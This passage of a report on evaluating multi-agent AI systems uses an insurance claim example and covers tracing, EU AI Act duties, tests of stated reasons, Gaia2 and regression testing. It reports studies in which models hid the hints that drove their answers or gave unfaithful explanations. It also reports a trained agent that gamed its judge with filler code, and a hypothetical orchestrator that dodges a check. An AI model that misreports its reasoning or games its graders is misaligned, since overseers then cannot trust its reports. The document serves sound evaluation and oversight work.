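| Did the writer wait for the estimator? | Yes | Yes |
| What price did the estimator receive? | Unknown | €4,000 before tax |
| What loss did the writer receive? | Unknown | €4,800 |
| Why did the orchestrator choose the outside estimator? | Unknown | Only what the orchestrator wrote |

The answer to the second question comes from the spans' times. The tree doesn't show it, because the orchestrator called both agents, so spans 6 and 7 would have the same parent even if the writer had never received the estimate. A link from span 7 to span 6 could record the connection, but the insurer's developers would have to add it.

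The trace also lacks the outside firm's own model calls and tool calls, because the firm keeps its agent opaque. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out another gap, which matters more to an auditor than to a developer. The standard attributes identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. The insurer would have to add its own attributes to show, for example, that the orchestrator was allowed to send this customer's photographs to another company.

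Suppose the stored output of span 4 includes the sentence "I chose the outside estimator because the quote is above €3,000." The trace is good evidence that the orchestrator wrote this sentence at 10:00:23, but it isn't evidence that the price affected the choice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Three of the duties concern records and explanations.

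| Duty | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | The provider must explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
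| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | On request, the deployer must tell a seriously affected person what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | 2 August 2026 |

The first two duties were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance weren't ready. For AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the changes came into force, less than a week before the old deadline.

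The right to an explanation still applies from 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended article, sets that date for every provision without a date of its own. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

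If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The burst pipe claim probably falls outside all three duties. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't list home damage claims. If the insurer used similar agents to price health cover, it would have to comply with them. Data protection law may separately entitle the customer to information about a decision that a computer made alone.

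A complete trace would meet much of the logging duty, although the law doesn't prescribe OpenTelemetry or any other format. The law doesn't require a log of the model's reasons. It also doesn't set a test of whether an explanation is faithful, so a company could satisfy a customer with a clear, plausible account that had nothing to do with the decision.

### Changing one thing at a time

The insurer can test the orchestrator's stated reason by changing the factor cited in it and checking whether the choice changes. The tester restores the orchestrator's input text at span 4, lowers the quote from €4,000 to €2,000, and changes nothing else. The new quote has to be below the €3,000 the orchestrator mentioned, because a quote of €3,900 would give it no reason to choose differently.

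A single rerun proves little because the orchestrator can choose differently on identical input. If it picks the outside estimator 90% of the time, two runs of the same claim will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of cases. The tester therefore runs each version many times, but needs to repeat only the routing decision, which keeps the cost down.

The tester also changes something the orchestrator didn't mention, such as the order in which its instructions list the two estimators. Suppose 100 runs of each version give these invented results:

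| Quote | Estimator listed first | Runs choosing the outside estimator |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | Outside (as in the real claim) | 90 |
| €2,000 | Outside | 85 |
| €4,000 | In-house | 40 |
| €2,000 | In-house | 5 |

The margin of error for the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Lowering the price reduced the share by 5 points, with a margin of 9, so the true effect could range from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4. Reversing the list reduced the share by 50 points, with a margin of 11. The orchestrator probably chose the outside estimator mainly because it came first in the list, and would very likely have made the same choice for a €2,000 quote.

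In the last row, however, where the in-house estimator was listed first, lowering the price cut the share from 40 to 5. The orchestrator therefore does take price into account, but in the real claim the order of the list was almost enough to determine the choice. If the tester had changed only the price, price would have looked almost irrelevant. When either of two factors can produce the same choice, the tester has to change them together as well as separately.

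The results also show that a stated reason can fail in two ways. It may cite a factor that made no difference, or cite a real influence but omit a stronger one. Changing the cited factor tests for the first failure. The second is harder to test for because the tester has to guess what the orchestrator left out, and the list of candidates (the customer's postcode, the agents' names, the length of the form) is endless. If the tester tries 20 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to matter by chance, so any surprising result needs to be checked with a second set of runs.

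Small effects take more runs to detect. The insurer would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%. It should also save the reason given in every run. If the orchestrator still picks the outside estimator for the €2,000 quote but now says "because the photographs show water damage", it is probably fitting its reasons to a choice it would make anyway.

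Even a careful edit can give the orchestrator a new reason for its choice. If photographs of a ruined kitchen appear next to a €2,000 quote, the orchestrator may choose the outside estimator because the mismatch looks suspicious. Changing the order of the list doesn't create such a mismatch.

### Experiments on written reasoning

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used the second half of this test, adding a factor and checking whether the model mentioned it. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would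 mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

The experiment had to allow for random switching too. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and, after seeing a hint, switches to the hinted answer on 20 and to one of the two other new answers on 6. Chance then accounts for about 3 switches to each of those two answers, and presumably for about 3 of the 20 switches to the hinted answer. The hint caused the remaining 17 or so, which is 85% of the 20. Anthropic took the share of switches in which the model mentioned the hint and divided it by this figure, so a share of 21% would become about 25%.

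In another part of the study, Anthropic trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These figures measure how often models fail to mention hints that researchers planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another, and then the reverse. A model that repeatedly answers "yes" to both, with a different justification each time, is not basing its answers on those justifications. The rate of these contradictory answers was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful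 when tested with planted hints and almost perfectly faithful when tested with question pairs, so a single "faithfulness score" for a model doesn't mean much.

Task difficulty seems to explain part of the difference. In 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that took real work to use, such as ones that required a calculation. The models then almost always wrote out how they had used the hint, because they needed the written steps to get the answer. A model can choose between two estimators without writing anything down, so it has less need to state its real reason for a routing decision than to write out its real steps in a hard calculation.

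In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) describe the published method closest to the insurer's test. They use one language model to change single facts in a question, measure how much each change affects another model's answers, and compare these effects with the facts cited in that second model's explanations. In questions about social situations, they found explanations that concealed the influence of a person's social group. In medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had affected the answers.

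### Tests on routing

Researchers have also tested how changing irrelevant features of the candidates affects a model's choice between them. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), Faghih and colleagues edited the descriptions of tools without changing what the tools did. GPT-4.1 used some of the edited tools more than ten times as often as the originals. The trained orchestrator in Uno-Orchestra seems to have similarly favoured well-known model names.

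The two experiments show that wording and names can influence routing, so these are good factors for the insurer to test. Neither experiment compared the model's choices with the reasons it gave for them, so they don't show how often an orchestrator conceals this influence.

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (June 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues report a "faithfulness" score for orchestrators, but they use the word differently. They tested more than 20 models as orchestrators of seven sub-agents, which they call executors, on 679 tasks. A group of agents made the tasks by working backwards from known answers and inventing the tool results that would lead to them. Each task has checkpoints with a fixed correct value, such as the name of a film's director, and the orchestrator succeeds only if it gets all of them right.

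Their score measures whether the orchestrator uses what the last executor found:

faithfulness = words of the last checkpoint that reappear in the next request / all words of the last checkpoint

The study counts tokens, but this example uses words for simplicity. If the insurer's document reader returns "€4,000 before tax" and the orchestrator tells the estimator "the quote is for €4,000", one word in three reappears and the score is 0.33. "Ignore the €4,000 before tax" would score 1 because it repeats all three words. The measure can help detect that the orchestrator dropped the remark about tax, but it can't be used to distinguish using a result correctly from merely repeating it. It also doesn't measure whether the orchestrator's reasons are true.

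The scores are also a poor measure of how well the orchestrators did. Every model scored between 58 and 70 out of 100, while the share of tasks completed ranged from 7% to 44%.

| Orchestrator | Faithfulness score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2 | 44.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.0 | 30.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.8 | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.2 | 7.4% |

The main subject of the study is how widely orchestrators spread their choices. Zhu and colleagues measure this as entropy:

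H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing executor i. Entropy is 0 if the orchestrator always picks the same executor and 2.81 if it picks all seven equally often. The insurer's orchestrator, which chose the outside estimator 90% of the time, has an entropy of 0.47 for that decision. Across the models, one executor received 67.7% of the first assignments, but by the sixth step the most popular executor received only 21.6%.

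Zhu and colleagues interpret this as growing uncertainty. Some of it must be, but these shares combine many models and tasks, and different tasks need different executors by the sixth step. Zhu and colleagues also describe the change over time with an equation borrowed from physics. They fit it mainly to the first six steps, and with six adjustable parameters it would follow almost any curve.

One of their experiments does show what influences routing. When they replaced the executors' outputs with clean, correct ones, the early swing in entropy shrank from 3.16 to 0.49 in the fitted equation, and when they inserted errors, it grew to 9.85. So faulty reports probably make an orchestrator's choices less settled. But entropy can't show whether the reason for a choice is bad, because an orchestrator that always picks the first estimator in the list has an entropy of 0.

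The study's orchestrators write a short "thought process" before each assignment, so the study could also have tested whether their stated reasons are true. In the published example, the orchestrator finds two files and writes that it is sending an agent to each "to maximize context". Removing one file or changing the order of the agents would have shown whether such sentences explain the assignments.

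### Doing without stated reasons

Testing an orchestrator's stated reason takes hundreds of runs and can still miss the real influence. The stated reason could even do harm, since a claims handler who reads "because the quote is above €3,000" has no cause to look at the order of the list. The insurer might prefer not to ask for a reason and instead write the routing rule into ordinary code, so that quotes above €3,000 go to the outside estimator and the rest stay in-house. The reason is then true by construction, because the code uses only the price. The trace needs to record only the price and the version of the rule, and a monitor can check every claim.

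Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily improve routing. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5, as orchestrator, got 30.2% of checkpoints right with low reasoning and 25.1% with high reasoning, which used about three times as many tokens. They suggest that the model's own reasoning crowds out the executors' reports.

Rules only cover choices somebody foresaw, and they usually leave several options open. For example, a rule that every claim must have an estimate before a letter doesn't explain why the orchestrator called one estimator instead of the other.

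Written reasoning can also reveal problems that a trace of actions can't. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor that read models' reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than one that saw only their actions and answers. Suppose the orchestrator writes, "The in-house estimator keeps asking about tax, so I'll use the outside one." The trace looks normal, since the orchestrator is allowed to call either estimator, but the insurer can learn from the sentence that its system is avoiding a useful check. To do so, the insurer must be able to see the reasoning, and many providers show customers a summary at most. As Wang notes, OpenTelemetry's spans don't expose a model's private reasoning either.

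The two positions are easier to reconcile if the insurer treats incriminating and reassuring reasons differently. A sentence about avoiding questions is worth investigating even if it turns out to be unfaithful, because a false alarm only means some reruns. The insurer shouldn't count a sentence about the size of the quote in the orchestrator's favour until somebody has changed the quote and seen the choice change.

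The customer doesn't need the orchestrator's reasons. The letter can say that the policy covers burst pipes, that the loss is €4,800 including tax, and that the customer pays the first €500. The insurer can check each of these against the policy and the quote, whichever estimator did the work.

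## Gaia2 and regression tests: when data, tools or models change

Even if the insurer tests a routing decision hundreds of times, the results may not hold for next month's claims, because customers, tools and models keep changing after the tests end. Changes can also happen during a run, as when the plumber corrects a quote while the estimator is working on it. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests how well agents handle such changes. Developers rely mainly on regression tests for changes between runs.

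### A simulated phone whose clock keeps running

Meta introduced Gaia2 in *ARE* (September 2025), a paper named after the simulator the benchmark runs on. The agent works for the owner of a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, calendar, shopping and cabs, and 101 tools for operating them. Time passes in Gaia2 while the model writes, whereas in most benchmarks nothing happens until the agent acts. An agent that reasons for a minute may therefore find that a message has arrived or a deadline has passed. The simulator adds any notifications to the text the agent reads before its next step.

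Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, describe 800 scenarios written by human annotators, 160 for each of five tests.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make a series of changes | Make every contact aged 24 or younger a year older |
| Search | Collect facts from several apps | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is unclear or impossible, and tell the user | Book yoga at 6 pm on six days, and ask if anything clashes |
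| Adaptability | Change the plan when something happens | Rebook a property viewing after a friend suggests another property |
| Time | Act at the right moment | Order a cab if no colleague has answered within three minutes |

In an adaptability scenario, the agent first does what the user asked and reports back. Its actions then trigger a new event, such as a friend's reply, sometimes along with messages meant to mislead the agent. In a time scenario, the agent may act at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

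Meta made 320 more Gaia2 scenarios by altering 160 existing ones in two ways. In the noise test, tools fail at random, the inputs they require change, and irrelevant messages arrive. In the Agent2Agent test, agents replace apps. For example, the main agent can't search the contacts itself and has to ask a contacts agent to do it and report back. This makes the main agent an orchestrator, and by default it runs on the same model as its sub-agents. The test is named after the A2A protocol, but it measures how well the agents work together, not whether their messages conform to the protocol.

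### All-or-nothing scoring

Each scenario has a reference list of the changes a correct run makes to the phone's data, such as sending an email or moving an appointment. The list also records which changes depend on others. The agent can read any amount of data without penalty, but its changes must match the list in number and kind. Ordinary software compares details that must be exact, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model compares free text. Changes that don't depend on each other can come in any order, which avoids the unfairness of requiring a single reference path. The agent fails the whole scenario if even one change is missing, extra or badly timed.

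This scorer matched the human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model that received all the criteria in one prompt matched only 72% and tended to pass bad runs. However, the scorer wrongly fails an agent that sends the right text through the Messages app when the reference uses Chats. In a training experiment, an agent also learned to fill its answers with meaningless code, which the scorer's language model accepted as correct until Froger and colleagues added a check on style.

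### Results from 2025 and since

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that five of the models passed. The column for the core tests is the average of the first five tests.

| Model | Adaptability | Time | Core tests | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 40.4 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.1 | 8.1 | 37.6 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
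| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5 | 7.3 | 28.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 failed every time scenario because it was too slow. When the researchers stopped the clock while the models were thinking, GPT-5 passed 34.4% of these scenarios, and Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to low to high increased its execution score from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but reduced its time score from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

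Delegation seems to have hurt GPT-5 badly, since its Agent2Agent score was 30 points below its core-test average. Waiting for sub-agents may explain part of this, because GPT-5 was already slow. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% on the 160 scenarios in their unaltered form and only about three points less with sub-agents. Its Agent2Agent score was ten points below its core-test average, mostly because the two cover different scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with delegation than on the core tests. This resembles the pattern in MS-Eval, where weaker models gained more from sub-agents than the strongest ones did.

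Froger and colleagues also tested teams that mixed Llama and Claude agents. The Llama-only team scored 8.5% and the Claude-only team 29.3%. The two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%, but the paper's text and results table differ on which team got which score. Using Claude as either orchestrator or sub-agent roughly doubled the Llama-only team's score. It remains unclear which of the two roles a developer should give the stronger model.

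Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with a lot. The rise with a little noise is probably chance. An agent that handles occasional tool failures may still do badly when they are common, so a developer has to test at a noise level close to that of the real tools.

These models are now several generations old. In June 2026, Meta's official *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had GPT-5 in first place, and Meta had submitted all 16 entries in September 2025. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2*, which collects results from elsewhere, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.7% in December 2025. Current systems probably score well above that. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (August 2026), a multilingual version, covers only execution, search, ambiguity and adaptability. It leaves timing, noise and delegation for later work because frontier systems were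 still weakest at them, even in English.

Some of the progress may come from training on the benchmark. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), all 800 core scenarios and their reference solutions are public. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) already uses Gaia2 to train models. Training on some scenarios and testing on others is fine, but anyone comparing two models needs to know whether either was trained on Gaia2.

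### Four kinds of change between runs

Gaia2 can repeat a scenario exactly because everything in it is simulated. Changes to the insurer's data, tools or models are permanent, and each kind of change affects its stored test claims differently.

| What changes | Example | What the stored test claims show |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Claims from abroad rise from 10% to 40% of the total | The same score as before |
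| The right answer for an input | The tax on repairs rises from 20% to 22%, so the burst pipe offer should be €4,380 | A pass for the outdated €4,300 |
| A tool's interface | The price database renames its "price" field | A failure if the test calls the live database, a pass if it uses stored replies |
| A model version | A supplier replaces the model behind the estimator | A different score, if there are enough claims to detect it |

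The plumbers' new quote form, which shows prices including tax, belongs in the first row because it is a new kind of input. The second row is worse in one respect, because after the tax rise a system that has the new rate fails the test and one that doesn't passes. Until someone updates the expected answers, a perfect score suggests that the system still has the old rate.

Interface changes are often the easiest to detect because something breaks, as when the old A2A client couldn't find an agent's address in a new card. But a renamed field can cause an error that goes unnoticed if the estimator finds no price and makes one up. Model changes are harder to judge because a new version may do some things better and others worse. Drawing on experience at Microsoft, aprilk (2026) warns in *Evaluating AI Agents* that an upgrade that makes a model more fluent can make it worse at choosing tools.

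The test can change too. Gaia2's scorer normally uses Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to compare free text, and it accepts 95% of the runs that people consider correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, it accepts 89%. A system that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore score about 86% with the Llama judge and 80% with either of the others, ignoring bad runs that the scorer accepts by mistake. A developer who upgrades the judge and the agent on the same day can't tell which of them caused a drop in the score.

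### Lower accuracy with the same agents

Suppose the insurer's system handles 95% of standard claims correctly but only 70% of foreign ones, whose documents are in other languages and currencies. Its overall accuracy is

accuracy = share of standard claims × 95% + share of foreign claims × 70%

If 90% of claims are standard, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5% of letters are correct. If the insurer starts selling holiday-home policies and the share of standard claims falls to 60%, 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85% are correct. The share of wrong letters doubles from 7.5% to 15%, even though the agents haven't changed.

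The insurer can predict this drop by reporting the two groups' scores separately and putting the new shares into the formula. The test needs enough foreign claims for this, because a set of 200 claims with the original mix has only 20 foreign ones, and a score of 70% on 20 claims has a margin of error of 20 points. With 200 foreign claims, the margin shrinks to about six points. The formula also assumes that the new foreign claims resemble the old ones. If the old ones were all French and the new ones are Greek, the 70% may no longer hold.

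### A weak step in a chain

Now suppose that each of the four sub-agents does its step correctly 95% of the time and that the letter is right only if all four do. If their mistakes are independent, the success rate is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81%

When a new kind of form lowers the document reader's rate to 85%, the total becomes 0.85 × 0.95³, or 73%.

The agents' failures are probably not independent, because a claim that is difficult for one agent tends to be difficult for the others. A faded Greek invoice may cause the reader, the policy checker and the estimator all to fail, but this spoils only one letter. The overall success rate would be 95% if all four agents failed on the same 5% of claims, and 80% if no two ever failed on the same claim. The 81% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case. After the reader gets worse, the possible range is 70% to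 85%, so the insurer has to measure the success rate of the whole system instead of multiplying the agents' individual rates.

Measuring only the whole system has a drawback too. A result of 73% would look the same whichever of the four agents had dropped to 85%. Tests of single agents can locate the fault, but only if their test data contain it. The reader's old forms would still give 95%, and the other three tests start from correct inputs, so they would also give 95% and wouldn't show what those agents do with the reader's new mistakes. Microsoft's *Define multi-agent success metrics* recommends both kinds, with system tests to measure the result and narrower tests to find the layer that failed. For the burst pipe, the tests could look like this:

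| Test | Input | Expected result | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator alone | "€4,000 before tax" | €4,800 | The orchestrator leaves out "before tax" |
| Routing | The whole claim | The outside estimator gets it | The estimator adds the tax twice |
| Whole system | Form, photographs and quote | A letter offering €4,300 | Two errors that cancel out |

### How many runs a comparison needs

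Before installing a new model, the insurer wants to know whether it would lower the success rate from 90% to 85%. The number of runs each version needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per version. At $0.79 per run, AOrchestra's average on GAIA, the two versions together would cost about $1,070. With only 100 runs each, the insurer would miss the drop about four times in five.

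Running both versions on the same claims requires fewer claims than testing each on a separate set, because only the claims on which their results differ affect the comparison. If 7% of all claims change from right to wrong with the new version and 2% change from wrong to right, the net loss is still five points, but about 280 claims are enough to detect it.

Repeating each claim several times adds less precision than it seems to. Froger and colleagues ran most models three times on the 160 scenarios of each test, and their margins of error match those of 480 independent runs. But an agent that fails a scenario once will often fail it again, so the true margins are wider. The insurer would therefore learn more from testing 680 different claims than from running 68 claims ten times each.

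### Microsoft's coordinator

Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a retailer that had outgrown its chatbot, which detected what a customer wanted and sent each question to exactly one specialised agent. The agents were all part of one program, so other teams couldn't reuse them. Microsoft's engineers helped the retailer turn them into separate services, each owned by the team that knew its subject. An orchestrator could then call several agents and combine their answers.

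In the first test, the engineers kept the agents' original prompts so that any difference would come from the new structure and not from better wording. Even simple cases with two agents were noticeably slower. Remote calls, planning, combining the answers and recognising abusive or off-topic questions all added to the delay. Microsoft gives no figures, and more formal benchmarking was still under way in June 2026. The engineers also wanted evaluation to keep pace with the architecture, but they don't explain how they combined tests of the components, the routing and the whole system.

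In Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025), a test first checks whether the router chose the right agents. It then checks, for correctly routed questions only, whether the agents found the right documents, and after that it checks the answer. A bad answer caused by bad routing therefore doesn't count against the agent that searched. Detailed error reports helped the team raise routing accuracy from the 70s to the high 80s.

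With this method, improving the router can lower the search score, a side effect that resembles the problem of foreign claims. Suppose the router handles 70 of 100 questions correctly and the search succeeds on 63 of those, or 90%. An improved router then handles 90 correctly, but the 20 new ones are harder and the search succeeds on only 12 of them. The search score falls to 75 out of 90, or 83%, even though the search hasn't changed and more customers get what they need. The team should compare search scores on a fixed set of questions before attributing the drop to any component.

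Reference answers also went out of date. Web addresses in the test data changed, and equally good pages appeared at other addresses, so the team stopped requiring an exact match and compared the pages' content instead.

Microsoft's *Agent Onboarding Process for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes how to add a new agent to a shopping assistant that already has many. For each question, a quick filter shortlists five agents and a language model chooses among them. Reviewers first check that the new agent's name, description and sample questions don't overlap with those of other agents. Before the agent goes live, they add it to a test copy and rerun questions for the whole system, because questions that used to go to an existing agent can go to the new one instead, even if the existing agent hasn't changed.

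On 2,370 test conversations with 26 agents, the shortlist contained the right agent 98% of the time, and the system called the right agent 95% of the time. Measuring both stages shows where to look for improvements. In about 50 of the roughly 120 failed conversations, the right agent was not on the shortlist, so the language model could not have chosen it.

Microsoft reports that the system kept calling the right agent more than 92% of the time as the team added agents. The team also added each new agent's questions to the test set, so the test changed along with the system, and revised an agent's descriptions until the results were good enough. Both practices make the figure weaker evidence of stability than it appears. A separate set of questions not used for tuning would be a fairer check.

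Agents owned by different teams change at different times. Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes coordinators that put everything a sub-agent needs into the message, with a version number on each part. A sub-agent built for version 1.0 of the conversation history can detect and reject version 2.0. Since the sub-agents store nothing between messages, their owners can test them with made-up messages, without running the coordinator.

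The version number helps only if somebody changes it. If a team starts including tax in the "amount" field without changing the version number, the insurer's letters will be wrong even though every format check passes. Handwritten test messages are also only as accurate as the tester's idea of what the coordinator sends. These coordinators summarise the conversation every ten turns, and a handwritten message will probably include the detail that a real summary left out.

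### Replaying stored runs

A company that keeps its traces can grade old runs again when it doubts a score. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) checks its company's earlier GAIA score of 77.6% by regrading 803 stored runs with the official scorer. The original grading was correct, but the total combined the best of three attempts on the easiest questions with a single attempt on the middle level.

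Testing a new version on old traces is harder. The insurer can give its new estimator last year's claims along with the recorded replies from the price database, which costs little and cannot trigger a real payment. But if the old estimator searched for "pipe" and the new one searches for "22 mm copper pipe", the trace contains no matching reply. The test then has to stop, query the current database and get today's prices, or use an invented reply. The more the new version differs from the old one, the less of the trace it can use. Recorded replies also hide any later changes to the tool.

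ARE avoids the problem of missing replies by simulating the apps. A developer can return to any step of a run, edit what the agent did and continue from there, and the simulator computes the new consequences. The insurer could also simulate the price database, but it would have to keep the simulation consistent with the real database.

### Trials on live claims

In a shadow trial, the new version processes live claims alongside the old one, but its letters are saved to a file instead of being sent. The trial tests the new version on the current mix of claims and with the tools in their current state. It also saves a lot of checking, because a claims handler only has to look at claims where the two versions offer different amounts. In the example with 280 claims, the handler would check about 25 where one version is right and the other wrong, plus a few where both are wrong in different ways.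 At 100 claims a day, the trial takes three days.

But the trial doesn't catch claims on which both versions make the same mistake, so it can show that the new version is no worse than the old one, but not that either is good. It also can't test anything that depends on a customer's reaction. If the new version asks whether the water came from the pipe or the roof, there is no customer to answer. Calls to outside firms also need care, because the estimator may charge for a second request.

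Sending the new version's letters to a small share of customers provides the missing reactions, but it takes time and may lead to more wrong letters. If the new version handles 10 of the 100 daily claims, collecting 680 claims takes 68 days, and the mix of claims may have changed again by then. If its success rate is 85% instead of 90%, about 34 more customers get a wrong letter during the trial.

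### Drift alarms

Microsoft's *Evaluation*, part of its guidance on multi-agent systems, recommends testing before release, then monitoring continuously with alerts and adding new failures to the test set. An alarm on the mix of claims is easy to build because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the insurer gets 200 claims a week and 10% are foreign, it expects 20 foreign claims, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4. It could set the alarm at 33, three standard deviations above the average. A jump to 40% would produce about 80 foreign claims and set off the alarm in the first week.

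The rise in the tax rate would not set off the alarm, because the claims look the same and only the right answers have changed. Monitoring more measures brings more false alarms. If the insurer checks 20 measures every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about ten false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index. The measures include how often the agents agree, how many messages a handoff takes and how often a person has to intervene. The index is 1 when behaviour is perfectly stable, and Rath counts a system as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. In Rath's results, tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones.

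These numbers come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on how Rath programmed the drift and don't measure how often real systems drift. Rath acknowledges that the long-term stability of multi-agent systems is still largely unexamined. The index can also miss a complete loss of agreement between agents. Agreement has a weight of 0.25/3, so if it fell to zero while the other 11 measures stayed perfect, the index would drop only to 0.92 and no alarm would sound. A high score doesn't mean that a system works correctly, because an estimator that has always left out the tax gets a perfect score, and fixing it counts as drift.

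To find errors that don't change the inputs or the agents' behaviour, the insurer has to compare some letters with the right answer. A claims handler who knows the new tax rate would find that fault in the first letter they check that includes a repair. Rarer faults take longer to find. If 2% of letters are wrong and the handler checks 50 random letters a week, the chance of finding at least one wrong letter that week is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.
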